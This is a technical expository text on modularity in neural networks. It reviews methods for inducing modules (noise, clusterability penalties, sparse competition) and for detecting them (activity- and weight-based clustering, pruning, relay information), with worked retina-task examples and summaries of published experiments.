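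This example shows why the kind of noise matters. Suppose a hidden layer must pass both L and R to two output units, and each is true half the time. One code uses a unit for L and a unit for R. Another uses a unit for (L + R)/√2 and a unit for (L − R)/√2, from which the outputs can recover L and R exactly. The second unit's activity would be negative when only R is true, so if activities can't be negative, the unit needs a bias, which raises its activity in every other case. The table gives the total variance of the errors at the two outputs, in units of the noise strength σ² and averaged over the four combinations of L and R.

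| Hidden code | Additive (α = 0) | Poisson-like (α = 1) | Multiplicative (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed, negative activity allowed | 2 | 1.06 | 1 |
| Mixed, activity kept at or above zero | 2 | 1.41 | 1.5 |

Additive noise affects both codes equally. So does multiplicative noise if activities can be negative, which fits Qian and colleagues' finding that a linear network trained with multiplicative noise stayed mixed. If activities can't be negative, the mixed code has to keep its units more active, so noise that grows with activity causes larger errors in that code. This effect is closely related to the bias in the example from Dorrell and colleagues.

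Qian and colleagues also derived a penalty that has much the same effect without any randomness. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise increases the expected squared error by

σ² Σⱼₖ Wⱼₖ² |hₖ|ᵅ

where Wⱼₖ is the weight from hidden unit k to output j. With α = 0 this is the sum of the squared outgoing weights, the same quantity that weight decay penalises. With α above 0, each squared weight counts in proportion to a power of the activity behind it. The researchers summed this expression over all layers and added it to the training error. For both α = 1 and α = 2, networks trained with this penalty became modular without noise.

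Among the other penalties, weight decay did not produce modules. A penalty on activity alone did, but it also left many units permanently inactive. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights made the connections so sparse that the cluster measure became unstable. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also encouraged modular connections. The analysis would predict this, because switching a unit off changes its output by its full activity, so the variance grows with the square of the activity. Modules were much weaker with sigmoid and tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, than with ReLU units. This may matter for older classifiers, which commonly used sigmoid and tanh units.

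When Qian and colleagues increased the strength of multiplicative noise in small networks, the connections became more modular, but the errors on new data became larger. Their main experiments used a strength that roughly balanced the two effects.

The method also needs a lot of data. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. To learn that y₁ doesn't depend on x₂, a network needs examples that are close together but differ in x₂, and each further input multiplies the number of neighbourhoods to cover. Qian and colleagues estimate that D functions require on the order of D·mᴰ examples, where m is the number needed for one. If one function needed ten examples, four would need about 40,000. A learner given the division in advance could learn all four from about ten. The published retina task avoids this problem because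 the network is trained on all 256 patterns, but few realistic tasks provide every possible input.

In one version of the task, two of the targets were combinations of f₂(x₂) and f₃(x₃), so the networks had to merge these at some point. The trained networks kept all four functions separate until the last layer, where they merged f₂(x₂) and f₃(x₃). In another version, the networks had to combine two inputs before applying the functions. They did so in the first layer and kept the four streams separate afterwards. The penalty therefore seems to confine mixing to the layers where it is needed.

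These results don't carry over directly to a classifier with one output. The combined targets were rotations of the original functions, which preserve all the information about both, whereas L AND R discards some of it. Under multiplicative noise, a hidden layer with separate units for L and R has an average error variance of 1 in the units of the table, because each unit is active half the time, compared with 0.25 for a layer with a single unit for L AND R. The same penalty might therefore favor merging L and R as early as possible. A classifier could still compute them separately in earlier layers, so an investigator would have to look there.

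### Prescribing the division

A designer can specify modules in advance instead of waiting for them to emerge. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks and rewarded those whose grouping of the pixels was close to a recommended one, with the left pixels in one group and the right pixels in the other. This worked well on the retina task, where the correct division is obvious. On a robot-walking task with a less obvious structure, recommending a division helped less than rewarding the population for trying many different divisions. Rewarding variety also improved performance on a problem that can't be decomposed, so it may help a search for reasons unrelated to finding subtasks.

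In gradient training, a designer can divide the hidden units into groups and penalise the weights between them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measure how well a weight matrix respects such a division by

C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

Clusterability measures how much of a network's connection weight lies within groups of neurons rather than between them. It is 1 when no weights connect different groups, and about 1/k on average for random weights divided among k equal groups. In an image classifier trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a clustering algorithm set to find two groups produced a division with a clusterability of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

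The researchers then rewarded high clusterability during training. In most experiments, they used four arbitrary groups of adjacent units, all the same size. Starting from groups chosen by the clustering algorithm gave slightly higher clusterability at first, but the advantage disappeared during training. This suggests that networks can adapt at least their weights to almost any set of group boundaries.

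Separating the weights did not separate the groups' roles more clearly. In the clustered CIFAR-10 classifier, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in an ordinary classifier also specialised in particular classes. Golechha and colleagues found little specialisation in language models, with or without the penalty. After clustered training, individual groups in GPT-2 could not make the correct prediction alone for about 80 per cent of the samples.

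For example, we could split the 64 hidden units of the mixed retina network into two groups of 32 and give each group a second-layer unit that turns on if any unit in the group is active. The final output is yes if either second-layer unit is on. No weight between the two hidden layers crosses between the groups, so C is 1 for that layer. But each group recognises only half of the yes-patterns, and neither indicates whether there is an object on the left.

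The penalty did make the circuit for each class smaller. Golechha and colleagues removed connections that did not contribute to recognising a given CIFAR-10 class and counted the remaining parameters. On average, ordinary networks needed 61 per cent more parameters than clustered ones. The penalised connections made up less than half a per cent of the network's parameters, so their removal alone can't explain the difference. Smaller circuits are easier to study, even if they don't correspond to the chosen groups.

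### Competition between groups

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* uses competition for inputs instead of a penalty on weights. The method divides a hidden layer into K groups and calculates each group's energy Eₖ, the length of its activity vector. For each input, it keeps the group with the highest energy active and sets the others to zero. Within that layer, errors on the label then change only the active group's weights.

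Without further measures, one group could win every input, since winning brings more training and more training helps it win. The method therefore converts the energies into shares that add up to 1,

qₖ = exp(Eₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Eⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the largest energy dominates. It then adds two entropy terms to the training error. One is the average entropy of the shares for single inputs, which training reduces, so that each input has a clear winner. The other is the entropy of the shares averaged over a batch of inputs, which training increases, so that all groups get used.

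With four groups, the best result is for each input to be assigned clearly to one group and for each group to get the same number of inputs. The entropy is then 0 bits for each input's distribution over the groups and 2 bits for the average distribution. The difference between these entropies is the mutual information between the input and the choice of group. It would be zero if one group got every input, since both entropies would be 0 bits, or if every input were spread evenly over the groups, since both would be 2 bits. The entropy terms don't use the class labels, so a network could satisfy them by sorting images by brightness.

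The main experiments used a small image classifier, trained on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. One hidden layer of 512 units had four competing groups. The comparison networks were an ordinary network and a network with the clusterability penalty. The table shows each network's accuracy and the mutual information between an image's class and the group with the highest energy, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With four groups, the maximum mutual information is 1.39 nats.

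| Network | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Class information | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Class information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 | 47.76% | 0.114 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.67% | 0.049 | 49.00% | 0.139 |
| Sparse competition | 57.84% | 0.649 | 48.94% | 0.493 |

Competition reduced accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet-100 but did not reduce it on CIFAR-100. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. The finer divisions in networks with more groups were largely compatible with the coarser ones, even though the researchers trained each network independently.

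The comparison with ordinary networks can miss specialised units, because the four groups in an ordinary network are arbitrary blocks of neighbouring units and the specialised units may be scattered across all four. A refinement of the method lets the groups compete, so that one can grow by taking units from its neighbours. In the four-group experiments, this raised the class information from 0.409 to 0.638 nats without noticeably changing accuracy. However, competition still requires choosing the number of groups and their approximate locations in advance, and the number and centres stayed fixed in these experiments.

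The results of switching off groups at test time were more mixed. In the second of the classifier's three fully connected hidden layers, removing a group lowered accuracy by 22.4 points for the classes that usually relied on it and by 11.4 points for the rest. That gap of 11.0 points was close to the ordinary network's 10.6. In the third hidden layer, the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. So even when the choice of group carries a lot of information about the class, the groups may not be much more specialised in what they contribute to the answer.

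The method also produces a different kind of division from the one in the retina task. It divides the images among its groups, as a mixture of experts does among its experts, so one group handles most dogs and another most vehicles. If one group detected objects on the left and another those on the right, the competition would switch off one of them on every input.

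## How can hidden units be grouped into modules from their activity?

An ordinary trained classifier has no competing groups laid out in advance, so an investigator who suspects that it contains modules has to find them. If two hidden units help to answer the same subtask, their activities should be related in some way. The usual procedure builds on this idea:

1. Record the activity of every hidden unit on a large set of inputs.
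2. Compute a similarity for each pair of units.
3. Cluster the units so that similar ones end up together.
4. Give the clustering a score.
5. Compare the score with that of a suitable control.

The procedure usually puts each unit in exactly one cluster, so it can miss a module that is a direction in the joint activity of many units.

### Four units of a retina network

The retina task can be modified so that a side contains an object when exactly one of its two upper pixels is on. As in the published version, 8 of the 16 patterns on each side are then objects. The network has four on-off hidden units. On the left, unit a is on when at least one upper pixel is on, and unit b is on when both are. Units c and d do the same on the right. Neither a nor b alone determines whether the left side contains an object, but a − b is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The output unit can therefore compute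 L AND R with weights of 1 for a and c, weights of −1 for b and d, and a threshold of 1.5.

Unit a is on for three quarters of all 256 patterns, b is on for a quarter, and both are on together for a quarter. Their covariance is 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Each has a variance of 0.1875, so their correlation is 0.0625/0.1875, or one third. The same is true of c and d. Units on opposite sides are uncorrelated because the two halves of the retina are independent.

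| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.33 | – | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | – | 0.33 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | – |

We can score a clustering with Newman's Q, using similarities in place of connections. Each cluster adds to Q the share of the total similarity that lies inside it, minus the square of the share that belongs to its units. The clusters {a, b} and {c, d} each contribute 0.5 − 0.25, so Q is 0.5. The clusters {a, c} and {b, d} give a Q of −0.5.

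Q depends only on the relative sizes of the similarities. In the hand-built network with 16 hidden units, no two left units are ever on together, so the correlation between any two of them is −1/15, or about −0.07. Using absolute values, the full set of patterns still gives a Q of 0.5. But a sample can easily hide such weak correlations, because with 100 randomly chosen patterns, unrelated units typically show chance correlations of about 0.1. In the four-unit network, chance correlations of this size between all left and right units would reduce Q from 0.5 to about 0.13.

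The control matters because a search over many possible clusterings will usually find one with a positive Q, even if the similarities are random. To check whether the units are related at all, we can shuffle each unit's recorded activities separately across the inputs. This preserves how often the unit is on but breaks its link to the other units. Comparing the clusters with those in untrained networks shows whether training produced them, and comparing a cluster with random groups of the same size from the same layer shows whether it does anything they don't. In small examples, a random grouping can easily be right by chance. Four units can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a random pairing separates left from right a third of the time.

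### Similar responses or similar effects

In this example, similarity meant correlation across inputs. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) investigated how much the clusters depend on the choice of similarity measure. It compared two families of measures. Upstream measures treat two units as similar if they respond to the input in similar ways. Downstream measures treat two units as similar if changes in their activity have similar effects on the network's output.

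Let hᵢ be the activity of unit i and h̄ᵢ its average, xₚ the value of pixel p, yₒ the value of output unit o, and E the error on the label. With K inputs, and with the sum over k running over those inputs, the measures are

- covariance (upstream): |Σₖ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)
- input sensitivity (upstream): |Σₖ Σₚ (∂hᵢ/∂xₚ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₚ)| / K
- output sensitivity (downstream): |Σₖ Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ)| / K
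- error curvature (downstream): |Σₖ ∂²E/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K

Input sensitivity is high if small changes to the same pixels affect both units. Output sensitivity is high if small changes to either unit affect the same outputs. Error curvature is high if one unit's effect on the error depends on the activity of the other. Lange and colleagues also used a normalised version of each measure, dividing the similarity Sᵢⱼ by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), which makes eight measures in total. Normalising the covariance gives the absolute correlation from the retina example.

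For each measure, the researchers searched for the clustering with the highest Q. They started with a quick approximate division, then moved randomly chosen units between clusters, sometimes accepting a lower Q to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum. The search also determined the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six in a layer of 64 units.

The main experiment used MNIST digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 units and ten outputs. In an earlier version of the study, Lange and colleagues trained nine networks at each of 30 settings of weight decay, dropout or a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. They discarded 21 of the 270 networks because their accuracy was below 80 per cent. For the published version, they added wider and deeper networks and compared each design with 100 untrained networks.

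The upstream measures produced largely similar groupings of units, as did the downstream measures, but the groupings from the two families had little in common. This might be because Q has several good maxima, so quite different clusterings can score almost equally well. To test this, the researchers took the best clustering for one measure and calculated its Q using the similarities from another. The results confirmed the split between the families, which also appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

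The agreement among upstream measures appeared only in trained networks, whereas much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained ones. Training also slightly increased agreement between the two families. Since nobody knows whether MNIST has a natural division into subtasks, we can't tell from this experiment which family is better at finding one. Lange and colleagues suggest that the families might agree more on tasks with a clearer structure.

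Dropout raised Q more than the other penalties did in the main experiment, with little change in the number of clusters. The researchers had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many units. They concluded that dropout makes the units within a cluster behave almost identically, perhaps so that one can replace another. A high Q is then poor evidence of subtasks. Six equal groups of identical units, with no similarity between groups, would have a Q of 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, whatever the units computed.

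### Why the measures can disagree at a single output

Upstream and downstream measures can disagree even when a network has perfect modules. In the four-unit retina network, the output unit's total before the threshold is y = a − b + c − d. If we treat the units as graded, a small change in any of them changes y by the same amount, whatever the input. Every pair therefore has an output sensitivity of 1, and no division of the units has a Q above zero. The downstream measure groups all four units together, while the upstream measure separates left from right.

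Normalised output sensitivity can't separate the units in the last hidden layer of any classifier with one output. If the output total is a weighted sum of the hidden activities, the output sensitivity of units i and j is |wᵢwⱼ|, which normalises to 1 for every pair of units that affect the output. Error curvature has the same problem, because the second derivative of the error is E″(y)wᵢwⱼ and E″(y) is the same for all pairs on a given input, so the normalised similarity is again 1 for every pair.

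Another layer between the modules and the output can reveal some of the difference. Suppose a and b feed a ReLU unit that is active only when there is an object on the left, and c and d feed a matching unit for the right. A small change in a or b reaches the output only when there is an object on the left, which is half the time. A left unit and a right unit both affect the output only in the quarter of cases with two objects. The normalised output sensitivity is therefore 1 for two units on the same side and 0.5 for two units on opposite sides. The left-right division still has a Q of 0 with two units per side, but Q is about 0.14 with eight per side.

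Investigators who use downstream measures should therefore look some layers before the subtasks merge. Upstream measures also work in the last hidden layer, but they don't show whether the network uses what the units represent. Two units that respond to the left half would form a cluster even if their outgoing weights were zero. Upstream correlation can also group units from different modules together if the answers to their subtasks are correlated in the data.

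The networks that Lange and colleagues trained had ten outputs, so merging at a single output can't explain their result. Two units in a digit classifier may respond to similar strokes but count towards different digits, or count towards the same digit despite responding to different strokes.

### Clustering by weights

It is also possible to cluster units without recording any activity. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a trained network as a graph in which the strength of each connection is the absolute size of its weight. They then looked for structural modules in this graph. Their score for a division into k groups X₁, …, Xₖ is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

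n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum, over all units in the group, of the strengths of their connections. A low n-cut means that the groups are well separated. If we choose a group at random, then choose one of its units' connections with probability proportional to its strength, n-cut/k is the probability that the connection leaves the group.

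In the hand-built retina network with 16 hidden units, eight connections cross from left to right if the output unit is counted on the right. The two sides have volumes of 72 and 88, so the n-cut is 8/72 + 8/88, or about 0.20. In the 64-unit network, which recognises whole patterns, every division into two groups has an n-cut of at least 1.

Finding the best division exactly is too slow for large networks, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method called spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of connection strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each unit's total connection strength. The method computes the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each unit k coordinates, and then groups units with similar coordinates. If the network consisted of k disconnected pieces, all units in a piece would get the same coordinates.

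Most of the experiments used fully connected image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units each, and divided the units into 12 groups. After ordinary training, the researchers gradually removed 90 per cent of the weights while training continued. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, since a few large weights can make even a random network look clustered. The table shows average n-cuts after pruning.

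| Training data | Trained networks | Shuffled weights | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same digit on both sides | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Independently chosen digits on each side | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Random images with random labels | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

The trained networks were reliably more clustered than their shuffled versions, but the groups were far from separate. An n-cut of 8.88 means that, on average, about 74 per cent of a group's connection strength goes to units outside the group, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling. Lange and colleagues suggest that the larger effect of dropout may be partly due to hidden units being near-copies of one another.

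The two datasets with a digit on each side resemble the retina task. In one, both digits are the same, so either half is enough to get the label right. In the other, the researchers chose the digits independently and used the last digit of their sum as the label, so the network needed both. As they had predicted, networks trained on the second dataset differed more from their shuffled versions. In a matching experiment with images of clothing, the difference between the two versions was much smaller.

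The results for random images make these findings harder to interpret. Images of random pixels with random labels have no subtasks, but networks that memorised 3,000 of them were about as clustered as networks trained on real digits. Networks that failed to learn the random labels were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. Clustered weights therefore seem to accompany successful learning, whether or not the task has parts.

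The result also depends on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues looked for two groups, none of the 40 networks they trained on ordinary MNIST and clothing images was significantly more clustered than its shuffled versions. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, most or all were. The method might therefore miss the division in a task with two subtasks, although these tasks had no obvious division into two.

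### Weights compared with activity

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) compared clustering units by their weights with clustering them by their activity. To cluster by activity, they linked each pair of units with a strength equal to the square of their rank correlation across a set of images. Rank correlation measures whether one unit's activity tends to rise or fall with the other's, even if the relationship isn't a straight line. For both methods, they used spectral clustering, usually with 16 clusters, or 32 for the largest networks.

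The researchers split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured how much accuracy the network lost when they switched off the units, and how strongly a single artificial image could excite all of them, which should be easier if the units respond to related features. They ranked each piece against its random groups, turned the ranks into values p between 0 and 1 (low if the piece did well), and averaged −log p over all pieces in a network. The average expected by chance is 0.98. The table shows the results for clusters that the algorithm found in the whole network at once.

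| Network | Accuracy loss: weights | Accuracy loss: activity | Shared features: weights | Shared features: activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 2.34 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 1.82 |

Convolutional networks, such as the VGG designs, apply the same small filters across the whole image. Hod and colleagues found that neither clustering by weights nor clustering by activity was consistently better. This surprised them because clustering by weights ignores how the network behaves on real inputs.

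A few clusters that stand out can make these scores high even when most clusters do not. In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing a typical cluster did less damage than removing a random group, whichever method had found the cluster. The clusters also did not specialise in particular classes, since the damage from removing one was rarely more concentrated in certain classes than the damage from removing a random group. This would make sense if the clusters handled subtasks that several classes share, but the tests don't identify any such subtask.

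Near-copies could also explain some of the results, because both methods tend to put them in the same cluster. Hod and colleagues argue that they do not explain all of them. In CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or weight decay, which should contain fewer near-copies, the average cluster was more important relative to random groups than in the regularised networks.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers returned to images with a digit on each side, labelled with the last digit of the two digits' sum. They clustered the first hidden layer and mapped how strongly each cluster's units correlated with each pixel. Almost all clusters favored one half of the image, more clearly than random groups did. This was true whether they clustered by weights or by activity, and neither method used any information about the two halves. The result is encouraging for a retina-like task, but it only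 shows where the units get their input. A group that responds to the left half doesn't necessarily compute which digit is there, and the experiment did not examine how later layers combined the two sides.

### Pruning before clustering

A stricter test is to train networks on tasks whose parts are known, and then check whether a method recovers those parts. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, did this with Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and with digit tasks. Their method clusters units by connections, not by activity. It first removes as much of the network as possible:

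1. Train the network, then remove the hidden units that matter least. The score for a unit is the size of its activity times the derivative of the error with respect to that activity, which approximates the effect of setting the unit to zero. Retrain and repeat until the network can no longer match its original accuracy, then go back one step and try smaller removals.
2. Remove the connections with the smallest weights in the same way.
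3. For each remaining unit, list the units in later layers that it can reach through the remaining connections. Cluster the units in each layer by the similarity of these lists, with a variant of Q to choose the number of clusters.
4. Merge clusters in neighbouring layers if most of their connections run between them.

Patil and colleagues first checked whether pruning was necessary. They trained networks on a function with four inputs and four outputs, in which two outputs depended only on the first two inputs and the other two only on the last two. To measure the link between an input and an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path and added up the products. Links between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than the others in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three. The deeper networks still gave the right answers, so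 the unrelated inputs can't have affected the answers much. Large weights along different paths may have cancelled out. After pruning, the expected separation appeared in the connections.

The method did best on Boolean functions when the network had more layers than the function had levels. In one function, two subtasks had separate inputs, an intermediate subtask combined their answers, and two further subtasks used the result. The method could recover all three levels in sufficiently deep networks. In shallower ones, it found only the two subtasks with separate inputs and merged everything after them into a single module. For a function with one reused subtask, it always found only one module in networks with a single hidden layer. A shallow network may have too few layers to compute the intermediate answers, as with XOR, so the clustering isn't necessarily wrong when it doesn't find them.

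For the first digit task, each input consisted of two MNIST images side by side, and the network had to classify both. The researchers trained one network for each combination of three widths, three depths (two to four hidden layers) and four random starting points. In 33 of the 36 trials, the method found two completely separate modules. This is a strong result, but the case was easy because the network had ten separate outputs for each image, so the two subtasks never had to merge.

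A second digit task, with two images as input, required merging. The images showed digits from 0 to 7, and three outputs computed Boolean functions of the digits' three-bit binary forms. The method usually found a module for each output. In shallower networks, it put all units in the early layers into one module and missed the division between the two images, but in deeper networks it recovered that division with high accuracy. It rarely separated units in the middle layers at any depth tested.

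A retina classifier with one output would be harder still to divide into modules. In its last hidden layer, every unit left after pruning connects only to that output, so all the units have identical lists and end up in one cluster. In the Boolean experiments, the method likewise recovered a subtask less often when fewer outputs depended on it. Pruning also changes the network, so the modules that Patil and colleagues found belong to the pruned networks, and the dense networks they started from may have solved the task differently.

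## How much task information passes through a given group of units?

Clustering can find units that behave alike, but it doesn't show whether the network's output depends on them. Each unit's mutual information with the class doesn't show this either. In a perfect XOR network, it is zero for both modules, even though the output depends on both. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that mutual information can also overrate units. If two units carry the same information, both look important, although the network needs only one of them. A better measure has to take the rest of the layer into account.

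Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one such measure, called relay information. They divide the hidden layer into a chosen group of units, G, and the rest, Z. Let C be the correct class of the input and O the network's answer. The relay information of G is the information that C, O and G all share, given Z:

I_R(G) = I(C;O;G|Z)

The information shared by three variables is the part of the mutual information between two of them that disappears once the third is known, so I(C;O;G) = I(C;O) − I(C;O|G). Conditioning every term on Z gives

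I_R(G) = I(C;O|Z) − I(C;O|G,Z)

In a feedforward network, signals can reach the output only through the hidden layer, so the state of the whole layer fixes the answer. (In a deeper network this is true of every hidden layer, as long as no connections bypass it.) Once G and Z are both known, there is no uncertainty left about O, and the second term is zero. This leaves

I_R(G) = I(C;O|Z)

Relay information is therefore the information shared by the class C and the output O that remains once the rest of the layer, Z, is known. If Z already determines the output, the group's relay information is zero. If the network classifies every input correctly, C and O are the same, and the relay information is H(O|Z), the uncertainty about the output that remains when Z is known.

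Hintze and Adami condition on the rest because a unit that plays no part in the task might copy the state of one that does. However, conditioning can also hide a unit that the network uses. Suppose an idle unit in a retina network copies the left unit but has an outgoing weight of zero. Because the rest includes the idle unit, which reveals L, the left unit's relay information is zero even though the output depends on the left unit. Recorded activity alone can't show which of two identical units the network uses.

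### Reducing activity to two levels

The simpler formula is exact only if we know the exact activity of the hidden units. Hintze and Adami studied networks whose activities ranged from −1 to 1, and they reduced each unit's activity to 0 or 1 before calculating entropies. They used k-means clustering, which splits the recorded values into two clusters so that each value is as close as possible to its cluster's average. In earlier work they had split the values at the median, but this counts every unit as "on" for half the images, which poorly describes a unit that responds to only one of the ten digits.

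Two images can then produce the same pattern of zeros and ones but different answers, so the reduced layer no longer determines the output. The second term can be above zero, and when it is, the simpler formula gives too high a value.

The error can be large. Suppose the last hidden layer of a retina network has a single unit with activity L + R, and the output is yes if this activity is 2. The unit relays all 0.81 bits between class and output. Its activity is 0 in a quarter of cases, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter, so k-means can group the 1s with the 0s or with the 2s equally well. The relay information stays at 0.81 bits if k-means groups the 1s with the 0s, but if it groups them with the 2s, the correct answer is yes in only a third of the "on" cases. Knowing the reduced state then leaves 0.69 bits between class and output, so the relay information falls to 0.12 bits.

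### Relay information in the retina task

Hintze and Adami did not study the retina task, so we calculated the values in the table from their definition. All the networks classify perfectly and have on-off units. The last column replaces the class C with the subtask label L, which gives I(L;O|Z).

| Network | Group | Bits about the class | Bits about L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, one unit per subtask | left unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
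| AND, one unit per subtask | right unit | 0.5 | 0 |
| XOR, one unit per subtask | left unit | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, one unit per subtask | right unit | 1 | 0 |
| AND, left unit duplicated | one left copy | 0 | 0 |
| AND, left unit duplicated | both left copies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND, 64 whole-pattern units | any 32 units | 0.52 | 0.17 |

With one unit per subtask, the left unit relays I(L;Y|R), calculated earlier for each merging rule, because the rest is just the right unit. If the left unit has a duplicate, each copy relays nothing because the other copy is in the rest. Testing only single units would therefore suggest that neither copy matters, so it is necessary to test groups as well.

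Relay information about the subtask label L distinguishes the left unit from the right one, which relay information about the class can't do. When the group is the right unit, the rest includes the left unit, which already gives L, so the right unit relays no information about L. However, an investigator must guess the subtask and label every input with its answer.

A high value isn't enough to identify a module, as the last row shows. In the 64-unit network, which recognises whole eight-pixel patterns, an arbitrary half of the units relays slightly more about the class than the left unit of the divided AND network does. But both halves relay the same small amount about L, whereas in the divided network one unit relays 0.5 bits about L and the other relays none.

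To find the units that recognise 3s in a digit classifier, Hintze and Adami replace the class with whether the image is a 3, and the output with whether the network classifies it as a 3. They call the result the particular relay information about that digit. If the ten digits are equally common, each of these yes-or-no variables has an entropy of about 0.47 bits in a perfect classifier, so no group of units can relay more than that about a digit.

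### The greedy search

A layer of 20 units contains 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible groups. To avoid testing them all, Hintze and Adami use a greedy search, which takes the best option at each step without looking ahead:

1. Put all units in the group and none in the rest.
2. For each unit in the group, calculate how much information the others would relay if this unit moved to the rest.
3. Make the move that leaves the most relay information.
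4. Repeat until one unit is left in the group.

The first round takes 20 evaluations, the next takes 19, and so on, for a total of 210.

The four-unit retina network from the discussion of clustering shows how much the result depends on the label. Units a and b together answer L, c and d together answer R, and all four together relay 0.81 bits about the class. Whichever unit the search removes first, the other three relay 0.69 bits. If it removes a, then c and d together relay 0.5 bits, while b with either c or d relays 0.56 bits. The search therefore breaks up the right module and keeps one unit from each side. If the label is L instead, the search removes c and d first and keeps a and b, the left module.

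In this second search, the relay information rises from 0.31 to 0.34 to 0.5 bits as units leave the group. This conflicts with Hintze and Adami's justification for the method, that a group can't carry more information than a larger group that contains it. That principle holds for relay information about the class in a perfect classifier, because knowing more of the layer can't increase the uncertainty about the answer, but it fails for subtask labels because conditioning can increase mutual information. Under XOR, for example, the whole layer relays 0 bits about L, while the left unit alone relays 1 bit.

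Redundant units can also leave the search without a unique answer. Hintze and Adami describe a layer in which three units relay all the information and two others together carry the same information. The search might break up either set, depending on which unit it removes first. It could follow every tied option, but this would take much longer, and they did not try it because they expected redundant sets to be uncommon.

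Their account of redundancy does not quite fit their definition of relay information. They say that removing one of two identical units loses no information. This is true if we ignore the removed units and measure only what the remaining ones carry about the answer, as they do in a proof about the search. The proof shows that, without redundancy, removing several units at once never loses less information than removing only the least important of them. But relay information is measured with the removed units known. In the AND network with two left copies, moving one copy out of the group leaves the other copy and the right unit. These two still carry all 0.81 bits about the answer, but they relay only 0.5. The printed algorithm differs from both the proof and the definition, since it conditions only on units removed in earlier rounds.

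Ignoring removed units can change the result of a search. In the four-unit network, a search that ignores them keeps c and d together after removing a, because this pair carries 0.31 bits about the answer and a mixed pair carries only 0.25. This version of the search departs from the definition of relay information, but for this network it is the one that finds a module without a subtask label.

### A test with digit classifiers

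To test the method on a network with known modules, Hintze and Adami trained ten small networks on the MNIST digits. Each had two hidden units and a single output, and learned to distinguish one digit from the other nine. They then combined the ten into a composite network with 20 hidden units, whose answer is the digit with the highest output. They did not train the composite further, so each pair of hidden units connected only to the output for its own digit. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with 20 hidden units on all ten digits at once. The small networks reached 98 per cent accuracy and the ordinary one 96 per cent.

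Hintze and Adami ran both the greedy and the exhaustive search on each network. Fewer than 0.9 per cent of all groups relayed more information than the groups the greedy search found. They attribute the misses to noisy entropy estimates and redundancy, and conclude that the greedy search is right in almost all cases. They may be right, but the figure doesn't show how often the search found the best group, because 0.9 per cent of a million groups is still 9,000.

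They then gave each hidden unit two scores for each digit. Its essentiality is the information lost when only that unit is removed from the group. Its importance is the total information lost during the greedy search up to and including its removal. The importance score adds up the losses because some groups relay nothing once any unit is missing. Otherwise, the first unit removed from such a group would account for the whole loss, and later ones would seem to contribute nothing.

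In the composite network, both scores identified the correct pair of units for each digit, apart from some noise. One unit from another digit's pair also seemed important for recognising 1s, but its low essentiality showed that it was redundant. Such overlaps are expected even in a network built from separate parts, because some digits look alike. Hintze and Adami note that units trained to detect 1s may also respond to 7s.

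In the ordinary network, by contrast, information about each digit was spread over many units in no clear pattern, which Hintze and Adami call "smearing". Many of the important units were not essential, which suggests redundancy. They conclude that the network had no clear modular structure and that any modules identified in it would overlap heavily.

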